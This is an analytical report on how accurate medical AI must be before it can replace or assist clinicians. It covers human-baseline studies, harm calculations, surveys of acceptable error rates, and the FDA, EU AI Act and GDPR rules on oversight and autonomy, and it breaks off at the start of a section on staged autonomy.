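*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a BMJ review of 81 non-randomised studies of medical imaging, found that many claims about AI and doctors rested on small groups of doctors. The typical study compared the AI with five clinicians, four of them experts. In 33 studies, the clinicians saw only the image. In the typical test set with a yes/no answer, 44% of cases had the condition. Only six studies tested the AI in real clinical care. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, yet 61 stated in their abstracts that the AI was at least comparable to clinicians.

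Five clinicians are too few to estimate a profession's error rate. Suppose dermatologists miss 10% of cancers on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between individuals. The average for five dermatologists picked at random could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%, however many lesions each one judged. Halving that range would take 20 dermatologists.

Later comparison groups have often been larger, but their sizes vary widely. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* covers 56 cancer studies, most of which compared a model with clinicians. The comparisons used an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of one to 109.

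Whether an AI matches human accuracy can depend on how experienced the human participants are. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies of generative AI, most of them at high risk of bias. The AI's accuracy was within one percentage point of non-expert physicians' but 15.8 points below experts'. The figures are out of date because the most common model was GPT-4, but a newer model could also match one group and not the other.

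Human baselines outside medicine are often missing or impossible to interpret. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced tests of how well AI answers questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human result, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The researchers may have tested people carefully, but readers can't check this from the reports.

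### What a report of a human baseline should state

Several standards now ask for these details. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out minimum criteria for diagnostic studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. Together with the FDA's guidance, these suggest that a medical report should state:

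- how many clinicians took part, how experienced they were, and how the researchers chose them
- what the clinicians could see and use, including the patient's history, earlier scans, zoom and any AI
- how much time they had, and whether their decisions affected real patients
- how the researchers selected the cases, how many had the disease, and how many cases they left out
- who or what set the reference standard, whether those people saw the AI's answers, and how they settled disagreements
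- how many cleared patients had a biopsy or follow-up
- sensitivity and specificity, with the underlying counts and a confidence interval that allows for differences between clinicians as well as between cases

A hospital that reports "Our dermatologists miss 10% of cancers" leaves out almost all of this. It would be more useful to report that 20 of its 24 dermatologists saw 1,000 consecutive urgent referrals in their ordinary clinics and flagged 45 of the 50 patients who proved to have cancer on biopsy or within a year, and that 30 of the patients they cleared never came back for follow-up.

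Even if every dermatologist missed cancers at the same rate, a 10% miss rate measured on 50 cancers would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. A hospital that required an AI to match "the human error rate" of 10% would be using a number that it can't estimate from its own records to within a factor of two.

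## Is matching the human error rate enough?

An AI that makes as many mistakes as the doctors it would replace can do more harm than they do, or less. Even when the harm is equal, people disagree about whether the AI is good enough.

Some argue that an AI must be clearly better than humans because one fault can appear in every hospital at once, its mistakes may be more dangerous, it may be unclear who is responsible for them, and patients never agreed to the risk. Others think matching humans is enough, because a missed cancer is equally bad for the patient whoever missed it. And some would accept a somewhat worse AI if patients would otherwise wait too long or get no care, or if it freed specialists for more important work.

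In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the right accuracy standard for an AI depends on its role. They imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a GP to notice a suspicious lesion. An AI that replaced the yearly checks would have to outperform dermatologists, but one that only supplemented GP visits could be less accurate. They say little about why a replacement should have to be better rather than equally good, beyond noting that AI decisions may be biased or hard to contest.

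### Calculating the harm

A hospital can compare two arrangements by estimating the harm each would do:

Expected harm = cases × error rate × severity × share not caught in time

Severity is the average harm done by an error that nobody catches in time, in whatever units the hospital chooses. The hospital should calculate the harm from missed diseases and from false alarms separately, then add the two. With an advisory tool, it also has to add the harm from errors clinicians introduce by overruling correct advice.

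Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients is choosing between an advisory tool that is wrong in 8% of cases and an automated tool that is wrong in 5%. A fifth of the errors the hospital misses are discovered in time because the patient returns, and each of the rest does one unit of harm. Careful reviewers accept 30% of the advisory tool's wrong answers, and hurried reviewers accept 80%. Both groups overrule 1% of its right answers.

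| Arrangement | Harm from the tool's errors | Harm from overruling right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory tool, careful review | 192 | 74 | 266 |
| Advisory tool, hurried review | 512 | 74 | 586 |
| Automated tool | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The automated tool makes 300 fewer errors than the advisory tool. It still causes 50% more harm than the advisory tool does when reviewers are careful, but about a third less than the advisory tool does when they are hurried.

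Those totals assume that all errors are equally severe. If the automated tool's errors were 1.5 times as severe on average, its total would rise to 600, the worst of the three. Such a difference is plausible, since the AI in the Danish chest X-ray study made almost twice as many critical misses as radiologists at the same sensitivity.

Counting different errors can also change which tool looks best. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two older chatbots. Grok 3 recognised 97.7% of critically ill children, ChatGPT-4o 82.9% and the nurses 37.2%. But 63% of the children Grok 3 flagged as critical were not critically ill, and its urgency ratings had the largest average error of the three. ChatGPT-4o's ratings were the most accurate overall, though a hospital concerned only with missing critically ill children would choose Grok 3.

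Some researchers expect automated tools to do better in this comparison more often as AI improves. In a JAMA paper reported by Southwick (2026), University of Pennsylvania professor Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argue that keeping humans in the loop will then probably worsen care. Eric Topol objected that the studies they cite did not test real-world medicine. Two of the co-authors have business interests in AI, one as an early investor in OpenAI and the other as head of a virtual care company.

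### The same fault everywhere

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of a software fault that makes it miss 50 cancers. The expected total is 50 missed cancers a year, whether the hospitals use 100 different products or all use the same one.

If the products differ and fail independently, more than five hospitals will almost never fail in the same year, so the number of missed cancers will rarely exceed 250. If all the hospitals share one product, they all fail together in one year out of 100 and miss 5,000 cancers. A health service might manage to recall and treat 250 patients in time, but probably not 5,000. A shared fault can therefore increase the proportion of errors that aren't caught in time, even if the error rate stays the same.

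Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, warn that AI could make healthcare more fragile by creating such single points of failure. It could also make second opinions less useful, because two hospitals with the same tool would tend to miss the same melanomas. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the general point that turning to another decision-maker protects people far less when the decision-makers' errors are correlated.

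Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that people exaggerate the dangers of a shared algorithm. They mainly discuss hiring, where a fixed number of jobs means that the same number of applicants end up without one, however many algorithms employers use. That argument doesn't apply to diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't stop another from being diagnosed correctly. They accept that applicants would have a better chance with a variety of algorithms if every employer hired anyone above a fixed score, which is closer to how diagnosis works.

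Their other argument, which applies better to medicine, is that discrimination and other problems may be easier to find and remove when all the outcomes depend on one algorithm. A software correction can also reach every hospital quickly, while changing a bad habit shared by thousands of doctors takes much longer. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and hospitals need a way to keep working while the tool is off.

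Requiring a lower error rate doesn't replace monitoring and a backup service, which directly address the danger of a tool failing everywhere at once. A tool that is wrong in 4% of cases can fail this way just as easily as one that is wrong in 5%, although its greater accuracy in ordinary years might compensate for the occasional disaster.

### Who is harmed, and who is responsible

An AI with the same error rate as doctors can still harm different patients. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, ask whether people would tolerate an AI that makes as many mistakes as humans but different ones. Suppose a doctor and an AI each miss 10 of every 100 cancers, and their errors are unrelated. Replacing the doctor with the AI would find about nine cancers the doctor would have missed, but miss about nine the doctor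 would have found.

The nine patients harmed by the AI could fairly complain that they were safer with the doctor. But if the hospital kept the doctor, the other nine would have just as good a complaint. If nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group, these complaints are a weak reason to demand that the AI be better than the doctor.

The objection is much stronger when the people who fare worse under the AI belong to an identifiable group. Suppose an AI reduces the overall error rate from 10% to 8%, but doubles it to 20% for the tenth of patients with the darkest skin. The overall rate still falls because the rate for everyone else drops to 6.7%, so looking only at the average would miss a serious harm. The hospital should require the AI to match human performance in each group, or keep clinician review for the groups where it doesn't.

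Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, raises the same concern about harm to minorities. She argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis. If a tool is known to work less well for people like them, the doctor may have to disclose that as a material risk.

Patients rarely choose which junior doctor they see or how long they wait, which partly answers the objection that they did not choose the risk of an AI tool. A hospital can give patients more choice by telling them about the tool and letting them ask for a human instead. But that choice means little if asking for a human adds nine months to the wait.

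Responsibility is a separate problem. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* argues that medical AI spreads responsibility more widely, and calls for combining standards, investigation and compensation. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

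A lower error rate would mean fewer injured patients, but those who were injured would still need to know whom to claim against. Insurance, contracts and compensation schemes can establish that. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a survey about children's scans, 75% of respondents said the hospital should be responsible if an AI made a mistake while working without a doctor or nurse.

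English negligence law also considers more than error rates. Berz explains that it weighs how likely and how serious the harm is, the burden of taking precautions, and the social value of the activity. She concludes that statistical superiority alone can't oblige a doctor to use an AI.

### The cost of holding out for something better

Delaying a useful tool also harms patients. Suppose a hospital's dermatologists miss 10% of the 1,000 skin cancers they see each year, and an available tool would miss 8%. If the hospital waits for a version that misses only 5%, and the maker needs two years to build it, the hospital will miss 40 more cancers in those two years than if it had adopted the tool at once.

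Supporters of a higher bar can reply that the maker has less reason to improve a product that hospitals are already buying. A hospital could adopt the tool now and make the contract conditional on improvement. If the tool only matches the dermatologists, though, waiting causes no extra missed cancers. The case for adopting it then depends on whether it is faster or cheaper, or can reach more patients.

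*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that a model only has to beat what the organisation does now, and that demanding a "sufficiently good" model in the abstract sets a standard that can be moved indefinitely. A hospital can avoid this by fixing its standard before testing, but it still needs a non-inferiority margin to allow for uncertainty. Emanuel says that nobody has good data on how often doctors misdiagnose patients, which makes the comparison harder.

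The case for accepting a somewhat worse AI is strongest when specialists are scarce. Lenskjold and colleagues' hospital in Copenhagen introduced a tool that diagnoses osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, so that radiologists could spend more time on complicated scans. In earlier testing, the tool's error rate was 13%, compared with 10–14% for human readers.

Suppose that the human error rate is 11% and the department has 10,000 knee X-rays. At 13%, the tool would make 200 more errors. If half of those went uncaught and each did one unit of harm, they would add 100 units. But if the radiologists used the time saved to find five cancers that they would otherwise have found too late, and each late diagnosis would have done 50 units of harm, they would prevent 250 units. Using the tool would then reduce total harm by 150 units, even though it is less accurate than the radiologists.

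The patients with bad knees would still be worse off so that other people could benefit. That may be acceptable for a condition that isn't life-threatening, particularly if staff later check the X-rays, as they did in Copenhagen. It also depends on how the hospital uses the time it saves. Sparrow and Hatherley suspect that hospitals will use efficiency gains to treat more patients instead of giving each one more attention, and here treating more patients would provide the intended benefit. But if the hospital cut radiologists' posts, the knee patients would get less accurate readings only so that the hospital could save money.

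A tool that makes more errors of one kind may also make fewer of another. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* describes a system for sorting patients in eye emergency departments. The system recognised 94.5% of urgent cases, compared with 96.4% for nurses, but it correctly identified 42.4% of non-urgent cases, compared with 25.1% for nurses. If half the patients are urgent, the system avoids about nine false alarms for each additional urgent case it misses, and if only a fifth are urgent, it avoids about 36. Whether the system is better overall depends on how much worse it is to miss an urgent eye problem than to see a patient sooner than necessary.

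### What people say they would accept

The Copenhagen department became interested in acceptable error rates when its knee tool got the first patient wrong. At a morning meeting in February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues asked the staff, including secretaries and administrators, what error rate they would accept from humans on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The average answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The tool's error rate was almost twice what the staff would accept from AI, but some human readers would also have exceeded the higher limit for humans.

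The averages come from only 44 people in one department that was used to AI, and their answers varied widely. The researchers also excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% for humans and 80% for AI. Including that person would have narrowed the gap between the averages from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) conducted a more representative survey for *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. In spring 2025, they sent questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. The questionnaire described three tasks: assessing chest pain, assessing a sore throat and detecting a heart attack on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). It stated how well humans did each task and asked how many mistakes an AI should be allowed to make.

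For chest pain, the answers were:

| | Nurse's performance | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, per 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients referred unnecessarily, per 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted the AI to do better than humans on the sore throat and ECG tasks. But only 45% of the physicians (about 225 people) and 31% of the public sample (about 155) responded, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

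The public respondents demanded no missed emergencies, but they also limited unnecessary referrals. Without that limit, an AI could avoid ever missing a serious disease by saying that everyone is sick, as Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*.

Existing tools for reading ECGs show how hard it is to satisfy both demands. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* pooled earlier studies and found an average sensitivity of 89.4% and specificity of 96%. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* tested a tool with a threshold chosen to miss very few heart attacks. The tool detected 97.6% of them but ruled out a heart attack in only 14% of the 5,031 patients, and 23 of the 706 patients it cleared were having one. None of the 23 had a STEMI, the type that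 usually needs the most urgent treatment, so the number of misses alone overstates the tool's danger.

People are less demanding of AI in some other surveys. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of whom had an eye disease, to rank different ways of reading retinal scans. The error rate accounted for 34% of their preferences and having a second reader for another 34%, compared with 11% for whether the first reader was a human or an AI. They wanted the result checked but had no clear preference for a human checker. The participants were volunteers, and the percentages depend partly on the options the researchers offered, which included error rates from 5% to 20%.

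### Should these preferences set the bar?

Patients bear the consequences of an AI's mistakes, so they have a good claim to help decide how many are acceptable. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that developers now largely set accuracy targets themselves, and that it is often unclear how much they consider users' preferences.

But using the survey answers as the standard could harm the same patients. Suppose an AI correctly refers 90 of every 100 chest-pain emergencies and unnecessarily refers 50 of every 100 other patients. It would fail the standards of both the Swedish physicians and the public. Yet a clinic that rejected it and kept the nurse would miss six more of every 100 emergencies and unnecessarily refer 16 more of every 100 other patients. Respondents who wanted the AI to miss nobody might well choose this one if the nurse were the only alternative.

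People's answers also depend on what they have to give up. In the survey about children's scans, 79% of respondents said they didn't mind how long results took if they were accurate, but 58% said they just wanted results as quickly as possible. At least 37% therefore agreed with both statements. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* reviewed studies that asked people to make explicit trade-offs. In those that used monthly or per-visit costs, participants would pay only $0.08 to $0.26 more for each 1% increase in diagnostic accuracy.

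People's preference between accuracy and explainability can reverse depending on how researchers ask. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey in which dermatology patients gave more weight to an AI's ability to explain its decisions than to its accuracy. But when British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate medical AI and a more explainable one, 86–92% chose accuracy.

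Professionals' preferences aren't a safe basis for setting the accuracy standard. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said that even an AI used only for decision support must match the best-performing dermatologist. Most dermatologists couldn't meet that standard themselves, and a less accurate AI could still improve their decisions.

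Surveys are more useful for deciding how to value different outcomes. Patients can say how many unnecessary hospital visits they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, and the hospital can use the answer as the severity of a missed heart attack in its calculation. Surveys can't establish how often each tool makes each mistake, so researchers have to measure that.

Patients can have reasons other than accuracy for preferring a human doctor. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consultations before surgery, patients preferred a human doctor with lower-quality information to an AI alone with better information. A patient can reasonably accept a higher risk of error in return for human contact, and a hospital can respect that choice by offering both options. It has less reason to withhold the AI from patients who would rather have the more accurate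 answer.

Public distrust can also cause harm. Emanuel says that people tend to forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. If an automated service led some patients to stay away, their untreated illnesses would be part of the harm it caused, even if it made fewer mistakes than doctors with the patients who came. A hospital can check for this by comparing attendance before and after introducing the AI.

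## How do regulators tie the evidence required to the degree of autonomy?

Regulators usually sort medical AI software into categories, based on what it does and how much harm a mistake could cause, and ask for more evidence in the higher categories. They rarely set a single accuracy figure. The maker has a lot of influence over the category because it depends on what the maker says the product is for. In the United States, some advisory software is not covered by this system at all.

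### Advice that the FDA doesn't regulate

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The makers of such software don't have to show the FDA any evidence before they sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
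2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The imaginary skin classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs. It is a device even if a dermatologist uses its answer only as a second opinion, and the FDA gives almost exactly this product as an example. The first criterion depends on what data the software uses, not on its autonomy. Who makes the decision affects the exemption only for software that works from written records, individual test results and published evidence.

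For that software, the fourth criterion is usually the hardest to meet. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also alert the clinician when patient data are missing or unexpected.

Two of the FDA's examples are tools that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The FDA doesn't consider the cancer tool a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, picks out the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression tool is a device because it doesn't provide these things.

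The two differ in what they disclose. Neither example covers how often the ranking is right, and the FDA sets no minimum accuracy for the exemption. The criterion also requires only that clinicians can check the basis for a recommendation, not that they do. The physicians in the CORA study could read the citations behind each answer but still often accepted wrong answers that the citations seemed to support.

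### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software had to offer a list of options instead of one specific answer, and it couldn't be for urgent decisions. The FDA was concerned about automation bias: it thought clinicians were more likely to accept a single answer without considering alternatives, and that in an emergency they wouldn't have time to consider any.

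The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that these conditions appear nowhere in the statute. Critics also argued, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), that the rule made developers "engineer artificial choice into tools" even when clinical guidelines pointed to one best option.

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, if guidelines recommend one antibiotic for a patient's infection, a tool can now name only that antibiotic. Under the 2022 guidance, it had to list alternatives to stay exempt.

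This is a sensible change for software that looks up a guideline. Listing a second antibiotic that no doctor should choose doesn't make anyone safer, and the developer can check in advance which patients have only one appropriate treatment. The change is riskier for a language model that reads the whole record and writes its own answer, because the model determines for each patient whether there is only one option. When it wrongly determines that there is, the doctor sees a confident recommendation with no alternatives. The guidance doesn't explain how a developer should prove that only one option is appropriate.

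The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The new passage still warns that people rely too much on software when they are in a hurry, but it omits the earlier statement that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. The FDA mistakenly left a few references to urgent decisions under the third criterion and removed them in a corrected version on January 29. An alarm that detects sepsis or a stroke is still regulated as a device, because a clinician has too little time to review the basis for it.

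Commentators disagree about how much the FDA's updates matter. Arthur Lazarus, a physician, worries in *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) that they put more weight on clinicians' judgement. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by Cooley, another law firm, calls them incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA didn't ask for public comments first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

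### The international risk grid

For software that is a device, many regulators have drawn on a grid that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published in 2014. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role of the software's output. Category IV has the highest risk:

| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Diagnoses or treats |
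|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it gives a clinician background or a set of options. It drives care if it guides the next step, for example by helping with a diagnosis or identifying which patients need attention first. It diagnoses or treats if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. If melanoma counts as critical, a tool that summarises research on moles is in category II, one that helps a dermatologist diagnose them is in category III, and one that makes the diagnosis is in category IV.

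The forum's 2017 companion document on clinical evaluation describes the evidence that makers should collect. Chen (2026), in *SaMD Clinical Evaluation*, lists three kinds. The maker of the skin classifier would first have to show that the features the software measures are associated with cancer, then that it processes photographs correctly and reliably, and finally that its output is accurate enough to be useful for the intended patients. Under the forum's approach, review of this evidence by someone independent of the developer becomes more important in the higher categories.

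The FDA had adopted the companion document as its own guidance. It withdrew that guidance on January 7, 2026, the day after it revised the decision support guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Yet the corrected version of the decision support guidance, dated January 29, still lists the document among the FDA's existing policies, links to the forum's copy, and refers readers to the risk grid. Device makers must still show that their products are safe and effective, but it is now less clear whether the FDA wants the evidence in this form.

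### Detection aids, triage tools and autonomous tests

The FDA's regulations for particular kinds of imaging software are more specific than the grid:

| Type of software | What it does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | Marks possible abnormalities on a scan that a clinician is reading | Clinicians read more accurately with it than without it |
| Triage tool | Alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent | Stand-alone accuracy, and evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter wait for urgent scans |
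| Autonomous eye test | Reports whether a patient has the disease | Stand-alone accuracy in the intended patients, under the expected conditions of use |

The maker of a detection aid has to measure how well clinicians and the software perform together, while the maker of an autonomous test has to show that the test stays accurate with ordinary staff and cameras. For software that only takes measurements, accurate measurements may be enough. The *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, advises that software automating a manual measurement must do at least as well as a person or an accepted standard.

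The FDA accepts a simpler accuracy test for triage tools than for detection aids because it restricts what triage tools may do. They can't remove a scan from the queue or mark a location on the image, and every patient still gets the usual reading. DERM and ChestLink can close a case without a doctor, so they wouldn't qualify as triage tools under this definition, although people often call such products triage.

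Even a tool that only reorders the queue can harm patients. Suppose each scan takes five minutes to read, and a patient with a stroke is third in line. If the tool misses the stroke and moves four scans from behind the patient's to the front, the patient's wait rises from 10 minutes to 30. A radiologist still reads the scan, but may read it too late. The maker's evidence should therefore cover waiting times as well as accuracy.

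### A new grid for generative AI

These regulations suit software with a narrow task and a fixed set of outputs. A chatbot can explain a diagnosis in one message and tell the patient to change a drug dose in the next. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments on how to handle such products. The paper doesn't set any requirements.

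Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, summarises the paper's proposed scale of activity. At the lowest level, the software gives non-directive information. Above that, it directs someone to act, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts fully autonomously. A second scale measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples, four of which fit together like this:

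| | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or directions | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The proposal deals with some ways a maker might understate a product's autonomy. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't make it less directive. The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. Software for patients might count as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to notice mistakes. The FDA would also treat needless escalation as a harm, so a chatbot couldn't earn a good safety score by sending everyone to hospital.

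The FDA is considering a two-part assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The software would first take standardised tests. Its maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, which could involve anything from running it on old cases to a prospective trial, depending on the risk. The software might be compared with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that the FDA might judge either the clinician and device together or the device alone, depending on the device's intended use.

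The paper doesn't connect these ideas to particular parts of the grid. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper leaves open how much evidence each part would need, how the grid relates to the existing device classes, and which generative AI tools count as devices. A maker could therefore determine that its product is risky without knowing whether it needs a trial.

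The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a product in one group of patients, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Those are good reasons to monitor every product, but weaker reasons to launch an autonomous one with less evidence, because patients are exposed to its mistakes until monitoring detects them, which took months in the DERM simulations. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed this trade in some cases, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

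The FDA received more than 500 comments. In *GenAI*, RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes the advice as widely varied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but recommends that the FDA refine them.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training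 and authority.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each case. An AI that reports normal chest X-rays on its own could comply if radiologists monitor its results and can switch it off. The article also sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors the overseers must catch. A hospital could give reviewers training, a clear display and an override button, and they could still accept nearly every wrong answer.

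These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that are now in force, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover

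Most AI medical devices belong to the second group. Machinery was exempted from direct application of the Act during the negotiations, but medical devices received no comparable exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. Their makers must therefore follow both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to its group is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so some automated products may avoid Article 14 for years.

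### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, and generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

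An AI that discharges patients alone could easily fall under Article 22, since European data protection authorities count decisions about access to health services as significant. A hospital might try to avoid the article by having a doctor approve each discharge, but the authorities' guidance requires the human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

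The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general description of its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the information about her. SCHUFA argued that it hadn't made a decision, because the lender had.

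The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. The applicant couldn't get an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, or from SCHUFA, which would say it had made no decision.

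Suppose a company's software scores skin lesions and a hospital discharges almost everyone with a low score. By the court's reasoning about credit, the score could count as the decision even though a doctor signs the letter. But that reasoning may not apply here, because the doctor may have examined the patient and have other reasons to agree with the score. The court also didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much.

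A high rate of agreement wouldn't settle that question. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases. A careful reviewer who rejects eight of those wrong answers and five right ones agrees with the AI 98.7% of the time. A reviewer who approves every answer without reading it agrees 100% of the time. Both might seem to a court to draw strongly on the AI, although the careful reviewer catches most of its mistakes.

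In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make such decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't reverse the court's view of what a decision is. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows more automated decisions, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use health data. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules.

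### A reviewer on paper

Most of these rules regulate a product more lightly if a person makes the final decision, but few check whether that person improves the decisions. Suppose the skin classifier diagnoses melanoma alone and is wrong in 5% of cases, which puts it in category IV of the international grid because it acts alone. The maker then requires a dermatologist to approve every answer and describes the product as an aid to diagnosis, which moves it to category III. If the dermatologist is rushed, accepts 95% of the wrong answers and rejects 1% of the right ones, the final error rate rises to 5.7%, even though the product is now in a lower risk category.

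The same move can have a larger effect elsewhere. In the United States, a maker whose software works only from written records could avoid FDA regulation entirely by having the software address its recommendations to a doctor and explain the basis for them. In the EU, a hospital with a competent reviewer could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the reviewer has only ninety seconds per case.

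The FDA's test for detection aids largely avoids this problem because the maker has to show that clinicians do better with the software. Regulators could extend that principle to any product that faces lighter requirements because a person reviews its output. They would treat the product as automated until its maker had measured how many wrong answers reviewers catch and how many right ones they reject, planting errors if real ones are too rare.

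This would cost makers more, so a regulator could limit the requirement to products whose mistakes can cause serious harm. Instead of running such a study, a maker could show that its software is accurate enough to act alone.

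## How can a system be given more autonomy step by step?

A maker that can't yet show its software is accurate enough to act alone can collect the evidence in stages, with clinicians checking less as good results build up. The general path has four stages:

| Stage | What happens to the AI's answer | What this can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software records it and nobody acts on it | Whether the AI copes with real cases, and how accurate it is | How clinicians and patients respond to it |
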